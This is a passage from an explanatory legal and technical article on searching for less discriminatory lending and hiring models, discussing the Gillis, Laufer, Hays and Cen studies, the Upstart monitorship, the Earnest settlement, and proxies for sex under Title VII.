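Most training methods use a smooth approximation of the number of mistakes, because the true count jumps whenever an applicant crosses the cutoff, which makes it hard to minimise. A model that is best by the approximation may not be best by the true count, so a search might fail because of the approximation. Gillis and colleagues give every applicant in the records a variable that equals 1 if the model misjudges that person and 0 otherwise. They then use software that can search such yes-or-no choices exhaustively. The software divides the possible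 models into branches, calculates the smallest gap that any model in a branch could have, and discards branches that cannot beat the best model found so far.

The search covers a set of linear models, which multiply each input by a weight, add up the results and approve anyone above a cutoff. When it ends, it reports the gap of the best model it found and a lower bound on the gap of any model in the set. If the two are equal, that model is the least discriminatory in the set. If no model satisfies the limits, or the lower bound is barely below the current model's gap, the lender has evidence that the set contains no worthwhile alternative.

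Gillis and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets: records of 10,459 borrowers supplied by the credit-scoring company FICO, German credit records of 1,000 borrowers, and census records used to predict the incomes of 32,561 people. They compared men with women in the German and census data. In the FICO data, they compared people with and without "thin" credit files, a distinction that is not legally protected but can affect protected groups unequally.

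The study used 60 percent of each dataset to train an ordinary model, either a logistic regression or a random forest, 20 percent to search for an alternative and 20 percent to test it. It also simulated two changes a lender might face, a decision to tighten credit and a fall in repayment. In all 18 audits, the search returned a model with a smaller gap, and in 14 it proved that no linear model could do better on the search records. The table gives the results for logistic regression under normal conditions.

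| Dataset | Gap on search records | Gap on test records | False-positive rate on test records |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 13.9 → 3.3 points | 10.2 → 2.3 points | 11.6% → 12.6% |
| German credit | 12.3 → 0 points | 6.9 → 4.7 points | 34.4% → 62.3% |
| Census income | 0.9 → 0 points | 4.7 → 4.3 points | 1.2% → 1.1% |

The reduction in the gap carried over to the test records in 15 of the 18 audits, which Gillis and colleagues consider a benefit of simple models. They give less attention to the limits on mistakes, which often did not carry over. In all twelve audits of the FICO and German records, the alternative approved a larger share of defaulters on the test records than the original model. The increases were largest in the German records, where the percentages in the table correspond to 17 more defaulters and 30 more good borrowers. Gillis and colleagues treat one default as offsetting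 three good loans, so the lender would be worse off and would have a strong argument that this model did not meet its business needs.

The German search used only about 200 people and 56 inputs, enough inputs to fit the quirks of so few records. The alternative refused no good borrowers in the records used for the search. A court should therefore look at both the gap and the lender's losses on records not used in the search.

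A certificate likewise covers only linear models with the same inputs, the same target and the same people. In the German records, no linear model could match the random forest without some slack. A lender might therefore claim that no alternative existed, even though another random forest might have had a smaller gap, or a new variable such as rent payments might have helped. Gillis and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that a lender could also choose a measure of disparity that happens to show no alternative.

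The choice of measure matters because courts usually start with selection rates. Suppose 80 percent of white applicants and 60 percent of Black applicants would repay, and a model rejects everyone who would default and 10 percent of those who would repay in each group. The two groups have equal false-negative rates, but the model approves 72 percent of white applicants and 54 percent of Black applicants. Gillis and colleagues' method can minimise the gap in approvals instead, but they did not test that version.

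### Four limits on any search

Laufer and colleagues show that four limits apply to every search, even one by a lender with far better data than Gillis and colleagues had.

A lender must choose a model before its applicants arrive, while plaintiffs sue afterwards and can see who applied. Suppose a lender has two equally accurate models. On last year's applicants, model A has an approval gap of 10 points between groups and model B a gap of 8, so the lender chooses B. On this year's applicants, the gaps happen to be reversed. Plaintiffs can now point to A as the less discriminatory alternative, even though B was the right choice given last year's data. If there were a thousand equally accurate models, plaintiffs could almost always find one with a smaller gap on this year's applicants.

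Judging both models only on the old data does not solve the problem, because plaintiffs could then offer a rule that approved exactly the past applicants who had repaid. That rule would make no errors on the old records but would be useless for new applicants. Laufer and colleagues prefer to ask whether the lender's search was reasonable. If a lender produces many models by the same random process, it should choose the one with the best balance of profit and disparity on the data it has. Plaintiffs can still argue that the data were unsuitable, for example because the lender trained the model in one country and used it in another. Testing both sides' models on data that neither has seen, as Fagan proposes, would also remove the advantage of hindsight.

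Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people apply for loans, and 900 of the white applicants and 700 of the Black applicants would repay. Each repaid loan earns the lender $1,000 and each default costs it $3,000. A perfect model would approve only the people who would repay, earning $1.6 million with a 20-point gap in approval rates. To close the gap, the lender could refuse 200 white applicants who would repay, which would cost $200,000, or approve 200 Black applicants who would default, which would cost $600,000. No rule that closes the gap can earn more than $1.4 million. A lender that insisted on earning $1.5 million could narrow the gap only to 10 points, by refusing 100 white applicants who would repay.

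Group size determines which change is cheaper. If only 100 Black people had applied and 70 of them would repay, approving 20 who would default would close the gap at a cost of $60,000.

A lender might use this arithmetic to argue that its disparity is unavoidable. Laufer and colleagues reply that the limit matters only to models that are close to perfect, and the models they tested were far from it. If the lender in the example earns $1 million, the arithmetic allows for an equally profitable rule with no gap, but it does not prove that anyone can build one, because it assumes perfect knowledge of who will repay.

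**Computing time.** Suppose a lender has five types of applicant left to decide on and, so far, no gap between its white and Black approval rates. Approving each type would move the gap by +9, +7, +4, −6 and −5 points respectively. The only ways to keep the gap at zero are to refuse all five types or to approve only the last four. The lender must also check that those four earn enough money. Five types allow 32 combinations, which a person could check by hand, but 30 types allow more than a billion.

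Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether a better rule exists is NP-hard, even for a lender that knows every type's exact repayment rate. No known method is therefore guaranteed to solve every such problem in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. But they also give a fast method that gets as close as the lender likes to the smallest possible gap. The legal question is whether a less discriminatory alternative exists, not which alternative is the least discriminatory, so the difficulty of finding the best model is a weak excuse for not searching. Gillis and colleagues' software also found the best linear model in most of their audits, often within minutes.

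**Harm to borrowers.** The legal test is whether an alternative serves the firm's needs, and borrowers' interests can differ from the firm's. Suppose a lender charges enough interest that the profit on one repaid loan covers the loss on one default. Its current model approves 500 of 1,000 white applicants and 300 of 1,000 Black applicants, and 20 of those Black borrowers default. An alternative approves the same white applicants and 400 Black applicants, 65 of whom default. Then 55 more Black borrowers repay and 45 more default, so the lender gains slightly and the gap in approval rates falls from 20 percentage points to 10.

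For a borrower, though, a default can mean years of bad credit. If a default harms a borrower three times as much as a repaid loan helps, the 45 extra defaults do as much harm as 135 repaid loans do good. The less discriminatory alternative adds only 55 repaid loans, so Black borrowers as a group are worse off under it.

Laufer and colleagues would have the search reject such models, which adds little work. If an alternative is an improvement when a default counts as much as one repaid loan, and also when it counts as much as three, it is an improvement at every value in between. The lender doesn't need to know exactly how much a default harms borrowers, but someone has to set the range, and many applicants would rather judge the risk for themselves.

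### Why a simple search can still work

Laufer and colleagues tried a search that any developer could run. They trained 10,000 versions of each type of model, then repeatedly drew 100 at random and kept the one with the smallest gap on one set of records. They tested the chosen model on a separate set and compared it with the average of the 100. The table shows the results for census records like those Gillis and colleagues used. The third column uses a score that adds points for correct approvals and deducts points for mistaken ones.

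| Type of model and search | Change in gap | Change in the decision-maker's score | How often the choice was the least discriminatory of the 100 on new records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, new samples | −4.5 points | −0.011 | 73% |
| Logistic regression, new samples | −1.7 points | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest, new random starts | −0.6 points | +0.013 | 30% |
| Random forest, new samples | −1.0 points | +0.012 | 37% |

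Every search reduced the gap on new records. With random forests, the chosen model was also slightly more useful to the decision-maker than the average model. But the reductions were small, and on the German credit records the reduction was not reliable because the dataset was small and the starting gap was already narrow.

The results in the last column could cause a lender trouble in court. Even when the search worked, it often passed over a model that turned out to be less discriminatory on new applicants, and with random forests it did so in most trials. The lender's own files would then contain a better model that it had considered and rejected. The narrow 2019 proposal would have punished the lender for this, even though it had searched honestly.

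### When a developer may stop

A lender that has trained 100 models can always train another, which might be better. Hays and colleagues base the decision to stop on whether the expected reduction in the gap is worth the cost of training another model. If training a model costs $50, and somebody decides that cutting the gap by one point is worth $500, another model is worth training only if it is expected to reduce the gap by at least a tenth of a point.

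The lender cannot know the average improvement in advance, but it can calculate an upper limit. The limit is the highest plausible chance that the next model will beat the best so far, multiplied by the largest plausible improvement if it does. After *t* models, Hays and colleagues put the chance at no more than

1 − ((t − 1)/α + 1)^(−1/(t − 1)),

where α is the risk of error the lender accepts. With a 5 percent risk, the limit after 61 models is about 11 percent. If the best model so far has a gap of 5 points, it can improve by at most 5 points, so the expected improvement is at most 0.56 points. That is still worth more than $50, so the lender should continue. The limit falls below a tenth of a point after about 450 models.

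The formula's figure of 11 percent is cautious. If 62 models all come from the same random process, the chance that the last one is the best is only about 1.6 percent. The higher figure allows for the lender having had unlucky draws so far. It also remains valid whenever the lender stops, which matters because a lender watching the results could choose a moment that suits it.

In Hays and colleagues' experiments, the true benefit of training another model fell to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than ten. Following their stopping rule usually meant training tens more models than necessary, and the rule did worse with logistic regression and with mortgage records. Training about 4 million small models cost an estimated $165, so the extra ones cost almost nothing, but a lender's models use far more data and would cost more.

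The guarantee applies only to the process the lender used. If a bank trains 450 random forests that all include the postcode, it learns that a 451st is unlikely to be much better, but not what would happen without the postcode. The method assumes that each model is independent of the ones before it, so it does not cover a developer who adjusts the settings after each result. It also assumes that the smaller a model's measured gap, the more of its advantage is luck.

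The lender could also place a low value on reducing disparity and stop early, but this would at least be clear from the calculation. If the lender had stopped after 61 models, a court could infer that it valued a one-point reduction at no more than about $90.

### What an outside auditor can show

Plaintiffs usually cannot run any of these searches on the defendant's model, because courts often let companies keep models and data secret. Training a comparable model may also be too expensive, especially if the defendant's system analyses written applications or video interviews. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes that plaintiffs estimate whether a better model exists, without building one of the same size.

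Cen and colleagues use the curve traced by varying a disparity penalty, known as a Pareto frontier, which shows the lowest prediction error achievable at each level of disparity. If the defendant's model lies well above the curve, some other model has the same error and less disparity. The method uses a scaling law, a formula that describes how error falls as models and datasets grow. Only one term in their formula depends on the size of the model and the amount of data, so the curve keeps its shape and moves down as either increases.

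The plaintiffs need the defendant to provide its test data, a small sample of its training data, the approximate size of its model and the approximate number of records used to train it. They train a series of small models, perhaps as few as seven, with different penalties. They repeat this at several sizes, fit the formula to the results and calculate where the curve would lie at the defendant's size.

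Suppose the small models have an error score of 0.40 at a gap of 10 points and 0.42 at a gap of 2 points, and the formula predicts that error would fall by 0.08 at the defendant's scale. The curve for large models would then pass through an error of 0.32 at the 10-point gap and 0.34 at the 2-point gap. If the defendant's model has an error of 0.36 and a gap of 10 points, the plaintiffs can argue that the defendant could have cut the gap to 2 points and lowered its error to 0.34.

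Cen and colleagues tested the formula only on artificial data, where it still worked when some of its assumptions failed. It assumes that the protected trait is unrelated to every other input, which is hard to accept for lending, where some inputs are proxies because they are related to the trait. The models it describes may also use the trait itself to make decisions, so the resulting curve could include an "alternative" that a lender could not lawfully use. Before relying on the method, a plaintiff should train the small models without race or sex as an input and check that the formula still fits.

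Courts may also want more than proof that a better model probably exists. The officers in *Adams v. City of Chicago* lost because no alternative procedure was ready when the city made its promotions. Cen and colleagues accept that judges might not find the estimate sufficient, and suggest that plaintiffs could use it to persuade a judge to order access to the model and data. That seems its most realistic use, since plaintiffs can get disclosure without proving that they will win.

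### How lenders search in practice

Lenders generally use much simpler methods than researchers propose. Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators from dozens of organisations for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026). Four of the paper's researchers also proposed the legal duty to search. The interviews largely describe practice before federal agencies abandoned the impact test.

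Every interviewee who worked at a lender covered by fair lending laws described a team responsible for preventing discrimination. Staff typically sort a model's inputs into green, yellow and red lists, ban the red ones and examine the yellow ones. They then test for disparate impact in models that approve or price loans. If the disparity exceeds the lender's threshold, they look for an alternative model.

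Most interviewees named drop-one analysis as their main method, although redundant encoding makes it one of the weakest. A few described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the least discriminatory among those that performed within 1 or 2 percent of the best. The choice of test can also prevent a search from starting. One institution compares each group's predicted default rate with its past rate, and regards the model as low risk if it does not widen the gap between groups. A model could pass that test and still have a large gap in approvals that another model would reduce.

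Lenders also disagree about how much performance to give up for a less discriminatory model. The business side usually decides, and many firms accept almost no loss. One interviewee had heard modellers argue that "a .000001 change in the AUC is meaningfully different" (AUC is a common accuracy score). Another described modellers who would reject an alternative that scored 0.49 on a different measure because the existing model scored 0.5. The same interviewee pointed out that firms may let a model's performance slip by 2.5 or 5 percent before they retrain it. A lender that tolerates such losses in its existing model will find it hard to convince a judge that a much smaller loss from a less discriminatory one is unacceptable.

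Many lenders also separate the people who build models from the people who test them for discrimination, because they fear that using race data to build a model would count as disparate treatment. At some firms, the modellers may not see the test results. One engineer described being told to change a model without being told how, which led to repeated guesses about what was wrong. Some firms have begun to let modellers run the tests themselves once they have settled on a best-performing model.

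One lender gives its modellers a tool that estimates disparities without showing them anyone's race. The lender limits how often they can use the tool, to keep them from effectively recovering the race data by running it 150 times. Hays and colleagues' results suggest that a useful search can require testing dozens of models, so a strict limit could end the search too early. The lender could reduce this conflict by having the testing team score a large batch of models at once and return only the chosen one.

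Lenders told Black, Bogen and colleagues that they searched for alternative models mainly because of regular government examinations rather than fear of lawsuits. A lawyer at one lender said that regulators expected to see documented searches, and that avoiding an unpleasant examination mattered more than the risk of litigation. An engineer said that firms mostly tested for race and sex and had little interest in other protected classes, because regulators seemed satisfied with that.

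## One variable put through the test: a borrower's college

A borrower's college is a typical partial proxy. It helps to predict repayment because graduates of some colleges earn more than graduates of others and have wealthier families to fall back on. It is also correlated with race, because many Black students attend historically Black colleges and universities, such as Howard University, while some other colleges enrol few Black students.

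Lenders have used a borrower's college in their models in several forms, and the most disputed is the cohort default rate. The Department of Education publishes this rate for each college, and it is roughly the share of former students who default on their federal loans within three years of starting to repay them. Everyone from the same college is assigned the same rate, including people who have never missed a payment.

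In 2007 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, compared lenders' use of the rate to redlining because it judged students by their "school neighborhood". In 2014 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, found that the student lender Sallie Mae had violated the Equal Credit Opportunity Act by using the rate, and a consent order made the company stop. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021) describes both events. It is the first of four reports from the civil rights law firm's three-year examination of the online lender Upstart.

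### An average in place of a person

Suppose 2,000 people apply for loans, 1,000 from each of two colleges. Of the College A applicants, 800 are Black, 200 are white, and 250 have high incomes. Of the College B applicants, 100 are Black, 900 are white, and 750 have high incomes. Within each college, income is unrelated to race. The default rate is 4 percent for applicants with high incomes and 20 percent for the rest, whichever college they attended. The overall default rate is therefore 16 percent for College A and 8 percent for College B.

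One lender approves anyone whose college has a default rate below 10 percent. Another ignores college and approves anyone with a high income.

| Rule | Black applicants approved | White applicants approved | Approved borrowers who default |
|---|---|---|---|
| College's default rate below 10% | 100 of 900 (11%) | 900 of 1,100 (82%) | 80 of 1,000 (8%) |
| High income | 275 of 900 (31%) | 725 of 1,100 (66%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |

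The first lender's rule produces a large disparity, but on a lenient reading it passes the business necessity step, because people from College B default less often. It fails at the third step because the income rule approves as many people, halves the defaults and cuts the gap in approval rates from 71 points to 35.

The lender's best answer is that college may help predict default even among borrowers with the same income. A 23-year-old's salary is a poor guide to what she will earn at 30, and she may have little credit history. If people from College B defaulted less often than people from College A with the same income, dropping college would make the lender's predictions somewhat less accurate, and a court would have to decide how much accuracy the lender must give up.

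### Upstart's eight tiers of colleges

Upstart approves and prices loans for banks and investors. Its model had more than 1,500 variables, including several about education, which the company said helped people with short credit histories. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, summarised Upstart's tests in 2019 but did not replicate them. In those tests, the model approved 27 percent more applicants than a traditional one, and the increase for each racial, ethnic and sex group was between 23 and 29 percent. This is a real benefit, but it doesn't settle the legal question, because a model can approve more people in every group and still leave a gap that another version of it would narrow.

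In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published the report *Educational Redlining*. The center had requested quotes on Upstart's website for a $30,000 refinancing loan to a 24-year-old New Yorker, changing only the college. A graduate of New York University would pay $3,499 less over the life of the loan than a graduate of Howard, and $1,724 less than a graduate of New Mexico State University, which has many Hispanic students.

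Upstart replied that the group had requested 26 quotes over two and a half months using one person's credit report. It said changes in that report and in the model explained about half of the price differences, and that the Howard graduate's rate was better than those in about half of the 26 quotes. The Center denied that the credit score had changed materially. Even on Upstart's account, about $1,750 of the difference between Howard and New York University remains. But we cannot tell from quotes for one hypothetical borrower whether Black applicants as a group paid more.

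Upstart gave more detail in its answers to questions from Democratic senators. It sorted about 2,700 colleges into eight tiers, mainly by their incoming students' average scores on tests such as the SAT, and gave the model the tier of an applicant's college rather than its name. More than 95 percent of historically Black colleges were in the bottom half of the ranking.

After talks with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, Upstart stopped using test scores and instead grouped colleges by their graduates' average income. It also adjusted the figures for more than 400 colleges where at least 80 percent of students belong to the same minority group. Suppose graduates of these colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $50,000. If graduates of one of the adjusted colleges earn $44,000, 10 percent above their group's average, the model treats that college like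 one in the other group whose graduates earn $55,000.

The adjustment removes the average difference between the two groups of colleges, but it does not help Black graduates of colleges below the 80 percent line. Nobody outside the company measured the effect of the changes. Relman Colfax tested the model only after Upstart had made them, and said it did not know whether the earlier version would have given different results. So the monitorship never settled the original complaint about the test-score tiers.

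### What the monitor found

On 1 December 2020 the three parties agreed to appoint Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The firm would serve until two years after its first periodic report (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020). It would test the model for disparities and look for less discriminatory alternatives that kept the model's predictive power. According to Relman Colfax, Upstart agreed to adopt the recommendations in each periodic report while the agreement lasted.

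In its second report (November 2021), Relman Colfax first tested whether Upstart's variables were proxies for race. Its statisticians trained models to predict borrowers' estimated race from all the variables together and scored the predictions from 0 to 1. Random guesses in proportion to each group's share of borrowers scored 0.434. The two main models that used Upstart's variables scored only a little better, at 0.495 and 0.480. No single variable stood out as a proxy, although the firm could not rule out that the lending model combined several into one.

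The year of an applicant's last degree was one of the variables that did help to identify people aged 62 and over, since people who graduated long ago are usually older. The monitor trained the model separately on younger and older borrowers, with and without these variables. They still improved predictions within an age group, so they were not just stand-ins for age. Upstart nevertheless agreed to limit how far back the model could distinguish between graduation years.

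In the first quarter of 2021, Black applicants' approval rate was still less than 90 percent of white applicants' rate. The monitor used 90 percent instead of the four-fifths rule because an automated model is easier to adjust than a hiring process. The monitor did not control for credit history or income, since the model might be able to use those differently or do without them. Women's approval rate was also lower than men's, but more than 90 percent of it. In Upstart's own figures for early 2022, Black applicants were again the only group below 90 percent. The public reports leave out the exact ratios.

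Black, Hispanic and female borrowers also paid somewhat higher interest rates, but the differences were below the monitor's threshold for action. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024) states that the monitor "did not find pricing disparities", which overstates this result.

At the second step, the monitor assumed that Upstart could prove business necessity, though this is a difficult question. Upstart's model predicts both whether borrowers will default and whether they will repay early, because early repayment costs an investor interest. Bartlett and colleagues argue that only creditworthiness can justify unequal lending outcomes, and a borrower who repays early is, if anything, a good credit risk. The monitor thought a court would probably accept both predictions as legitimate but noted that the law is unsettled.

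### Two alternative models

The monitor then tried many combinations of Upstart's existing variables, retraining the model and adjusting its settings. It would not recommend a model that produced a new disparity or much less accurate risk predictions for another group. Most candidates lost too much accuracy or failed to narrow the gap. In its third report (September 2022), Relman Colfax focused on two, which it called Model 2 and Model 4. The table compares them with Upstart's model.

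| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Black applicants' approval rate relative to white applicants' | Improved | Improved more, to at least 90% |
| Number of applicants accepting loans | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Ability to identify defaulters | About the same | Missed more defaulters, but wrongly flagged fewer people who would repay |

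The error points come from a measure that Upstart keeps confidential. The public report also does not list the variables each model dropped, so outsiders cannot tell whether college was among them.

Upstart would have earned more under either model because it collects a fee for each loan, while the lenders and investors would have borne the loss. The profit estimates probably overstate that loss because they assume that the predictions of Upstart's current model are correct. If that model wrongly predicts that someone will default, the calculation counts a loan to that person as a bad one. The monitor found that the model had predicted too many defaults on loans from 2017 and early 2018.

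The last row of the table matters most for Model 2. The error measure covers both default and early repayment, and Model 2 identified defaulters as well as Upstart's model did, so most of its extra error presumably came from predicting early repayment. If a court held that creditworthiness was the only legitimate need, Model 2 would have met that need about equally well, and Upstart would have had little reason to reject the model.

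### Whether 4.8 points is a real loss

The monitor and Upstart disagreed about how to judge the alternative model's extra error. Both split past loans into slices, trained the model on all but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this until they had tested every slice. Suppose the current model's errors on five slices are 980, 990, 1,000, 1,010 and 1,020, and the alternative's error is 5 points higher on each.

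The monitor looked at how much the current model's error varied. In this example, the error averages 1,000 and typically varies by about 7 points either way. The alternative's error averages 1,005, which is within that range, so the monitor would accept it. Upstart compared the two models slice by slice. The alternative is worse by 5 points on every slice, so Upstart would reject it.

For Upstart's real model, the monitor calculated a margin of 10 points, which Model 2 met and Model 4 did not. With the 15 or more slices that Upstart used, the margin would have been closer to 5 points, and Model 2 would barely have passed.

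Upstart's method is better for deciding which model is more accurate. A difficult slice is difficult for both models, so variation between slices reveals little about the difference between the models. But with enough data, Upstart's test would detect a difference too small to affect anyone's profits. The monitor was right that the legal question is whether the loss matters to the business, but the margin of error does not measure that. Upstart normally updates its model only when the new version reduces error by at least one point, which suggests that it would consider 4.8 points worthwhile.

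The monitor had some evidence that such differences might disappear in use. It trained a baseline model and a less discriminatory alternative on loans made before December 2018. On held-out loans from the same period, the alternative was 8.9 points worse. On loans from the first quarter of 2019, it was only 0.4 points worse, and it did better on two of five slices. But the test used a simplified version of Upstart's model and covered only one quarter. The monitor had also used loans up to early 2021 to choose which variables the alternative would drop, so the 2019 loans were not a completely fresh test.

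The results also qualify the claim by Black and colleagues that an equally accurate but less discriminatory model almost always exists. Relman Colfax found that alternatives often score worse on the lender's chosen measure, because the lender has optimised its model for that measure. Model 2 supports the claim only if a loss of 4.8 points counts as equal accuracy.

### How the monitorship ended

Upstart replaced its model before the monitor finished. The monitor said it would probably have recommended Model 2, but it saw no point in telling Upstart to adopt a version of an outdated model. Instead, it recommended that Upstart search for alternatives whenever it updated the model and adopt any that fell within the margin of error.

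According to Relman Colfax's final report (March 2024), Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's other advice. The company adopted the 90 percent threshold and began searching for alternatives whenever a group fell below it. But it refused to use the margin of error to judge those alternatives, arguing that the company depends on investors who are very sensitive to accuracy. The monitor replied that a lender insisting on equal accuracy will rarely, if ever, adopt an alternative, and that its tests risk becoming "window-dressing". Upstart said its own approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

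Relman Colfax conceded that a court could side with Upstart, or could require it to give up even more accuracy than the monitor had recommended. Upstart also offered to develop a programme of lower interest rates for disadvantaged applicants, selected by neighbourhood, but the monitor and the two groups declined to help design or endorse it. National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities* quoted a company statement that called the gap in approvals "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities".

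### The Earnest settlement

In 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle claims about its lending, including its use of cohort default rates. The terms are in the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office accepted in place of a lawsuit. Earnest denied the allegations.

Until 13 September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans assigned each applicant points based on their college's cohort default rate. Staff chose the model's variables and weights themselves, on the theory that they would predict default. The state alleged that using the cohort default rate penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants, in both approvals and loan terms, and that every use of it violated the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and therefore the state's consumer protection law. The settlement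 gives no figures for the gap.

The state also alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact. Earnest's staff chose the reasons they gave rejected applicants from a menu, and some versions of it left out educational variables. An applicant rejected because of their college might therefore have been given a different reason and had no reason to suspect that college mattered. The state also claimed that underwriters overrode the model without written rules, and that Earnest automatically rejected applicants who lacked at least a green card.

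Earnest agreed never to use cohort default rates or college rankings in its models. It must test its lending models for discrimination every year and after events such as an update, and report to the state annually. It must also keep a record of each model's training data, settings and test results. For every applicant, it must keep the inputs, the predicted risk and, if it makes the loan, the repayment history. These records may prove more useful than the ban, because an investigator could use them to build alternative models and compare them with Earnest's.

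But the settlement sets no limit on disparities and does not mention less discriminatory alternatives. Earnest must modify its models as necessary to comply with the law, but the settlement does not specify how much accuracy it must give up to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. Upstart and its monitor could not resolve the same question.

The ban is also narrow. Earnest could still judge applicants by their college using graduates' average income, as Upstart does. Removing a variable may not remove its influence either. The state alleged that Earnest designed a later model for new student loans partly to copy its earlier refinancing decisions. If any of those decisions used cohort default rates, the later model could have learned to penalise the same applicants through other variables.

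### Removing, replacing and retraining

Only retraining has a measured result. When tested on 100,000 past applications, Model 2 and Model 4 narrowed the racial gap in approvals by a statistically significant amount. But Upstart never used either model, so nobody knows how they would have performed on new applicants. Earnest removed the cohort default rate years before it settled, and neither the company nor the state published approval rates from before and after the change.

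Neither company tested the remedy in the worked example, judging applicants by their own finances instead of their college. Upstart's model already used individual data alongside the college tier, so the obvious experiment was to remove the tier, retrain the model, and report the change in error and approval rates. The monitor may have tested a model without the tier, but the public reports do not give a result for one. Without that result, nobody outside the company can say whether the college variable improved the model enough to justify its effect on Black applicants.

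In Upstart's case, the outcome depended on the third step, specifically on how close an alternative has to come to the original. The Earnest dispute ended before anyone had to propose an alternative. No judge ruled on a less discriminatory model in either case, because Upstart's involved a private agreement and Earnest's ended in a settlement.

Settlements can still influence other lenders. In interviews that Black and colleagues conducted about fair lending programmes, a lawyer said co-workers used each new settlement to argue internally for higher standards. The Earnest settlement gives other lenders a reason to stop using cohort default rates and to test their models every year, but not to accept any loss of accuracy.

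## Perfect substitutes for sex and age

A borrower's college is only loosely correlated with race, so the dispute over using it was mainly about how much accuracy a lender should give up. A perfect substitute reveals the trait in every case, and a company that uses one may not get to argue about business necessity or less discriminatory alternatives.

Fagan suggests otherwise for sex and age. He writes that the law may permit perfect substitutes for these traits when a business needs them, and that the outcome will depend on whether alternatives are available. He cites no authority for this, and it conflicts with his own note elsewhere in the article, which equates knowingly using a near-perfect substitute with disparate treatment and treats the user as strictly liable. Proving a need or a lack of alternatives does not help an employer that is strictly liable. Congress wrote different rules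 for sex and for age, and its age rules differ for employers and lenders, so Fagan's claim has to be checked against each.

### Sex in hiring and promotion

Suppose a warehouse company uses a model to choose supervisors, partly by predicting who will leave within a year. The model has no field for sex, but it has one for uniform codes, which begin with W for women and M for men. In the company's records, 12 of every 100 men and 20 of every 100 women leave within a year. The code therefore improves the predictions, and the company has a legitimate interest in keeping its supervisors.

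If the managers use the code because they know it reveals sex, a court would almost certainly treat the model as using sex itself. Under section 703(k)(2) of Title VII, which Congress added in 1991, business necessity is no defence to a claim of intentional discrimination. So the company cannot win by proving that the code predicts departures, and the women need not propose a better model. Fagan's claim is therefore wrong on these facts.

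The accuracy of the averages makes no difference. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the department made its female employees pay 14.84 percent more into the pension fund than men, because women on average live longer and collect more. It argued that the difference reflected longevity, not sex. The Supreme Court accepted the figures but held that a true generalisation about women did not justify charging more to an individual woman it did not fit. Many women die younger than the average man, and the department could not tell in advance which ones would. The warehouse code likewise marks down all 100 women because 20 of them leave, although the other 80 stay.

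The answer changes if nobody knew what the uniform code meant, since a model with 1,500 inputs could pick it up without any manager noticing. The women would then have a disparate impact claim, the company could plead business necessity, and the women would have to offer an alternative, much as Fagan describes. That should not be hard, because they could propose the same model without the code. The company could object that this model predicts less well, but all of the lost accuracy comes from knowing each worker's sex, and after *Manhart* an employer can hardly count that as a legitimate need. If the managers kept the code after learning from the lawsuit what it meant, they could no longer claim ignorance.

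### The bona fide occupational qualification

Title VII's one defence for open use of sex allows an employer to use religion, sex or national origin where it is a bona fide occupational qualification (BFOQ) "reasonably necessary to the normal operation" of the business. Judges read this narrowly. In *Diaz v. Pan American World Airways* (1971), the airline hired only women as cabin attendants and had evidence that passengers preferred them. The Fifth Circuit held that the airline could exclude men only if hiring them would undermine the essence of its business, which was carrying passengers safely. Sex might well have been predictive in a model trained on passenger ratings, but that would not have justified the policy.

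*Dothard*, which struck down Alabama's height and weight minimums, also produced one of the few rulings to uphold a BFOQ defence. Alabama barred women from guard jobs that involved close contact with inmates in its maximum-security prisons for men. Because the rule explicitly excluded women, the state needed a BFOQ, and the Supreme Court found one. The prisons were violent and badly understaffed, and housed sex offenders among the other inmates. The majority thought that assaults on a female guard because of her sex would endanger both her and control of the prison. Justice Thurgood Marshall argued in dissent that the state should punish the attackers rather than deny women jobs.

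The Court was stricter in *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991). Johnson Controls made batteries, which exposed its workers to lead, a metal that can harm a fetus. From 1982 it kept women out of those jobs unless they had medical proof that they could not bear children. The appeals court treated this as a neutral rule and upheld it as a business necessity. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the policy classified workers by sex, partly because the company ignored evidence that lead also harms men's ability to have healthy children. It also held that a benevolent motive did not make the policy neutral. The company therefore needed a BFOQ, which it lacked because fertile women made batteries as well as anyone else.

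The ability to bear children is a one-way substitute for sex. Excluding only women was enough for the Court to treat the policy as a sex rule, even though it did not exclude all women. An employer therefore cannot avoid that treatment by choosing a variable that covers most women but not all.

Alternatives matter to this defence, though not in the way Fagan suggests. In *Breiner v. Nevada Department of Corrections* (2010), Nevada reserved three lieutenant posts at a women's prison for women after a scandal over sexual abuse by male guards. The Ninth Circuit rejected the defence, in part because the state could have screened and supervised male officers more carefully. An employer that could use a less discriminatory method is therefore likely to lose. The employer bears the burden of proof, and the lack of an alternative is not enough unless sex also bears on the ability to do the job.

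Congress left race and colour out of the BFOQ provision, so an employer that deliberately uses a perfect substitute for race has no defence. The dispute is then only about whether the variable counts as race. In *Rogers v. American Airlines* (1981), a Black employee challenged a ban on cornrows, which Fagan lists among his near-perfect substitutes, and the court sided with the airline. California and several other states have since passed laws against such bans.

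### Age and years of service

The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects workers aged forty and over. It has its own BFOQ defence and also lets employers rely on "reasonable factors other than age". An employer that uses a variable correlated with age therefore has to know whether a court will treat it as age or as something else.

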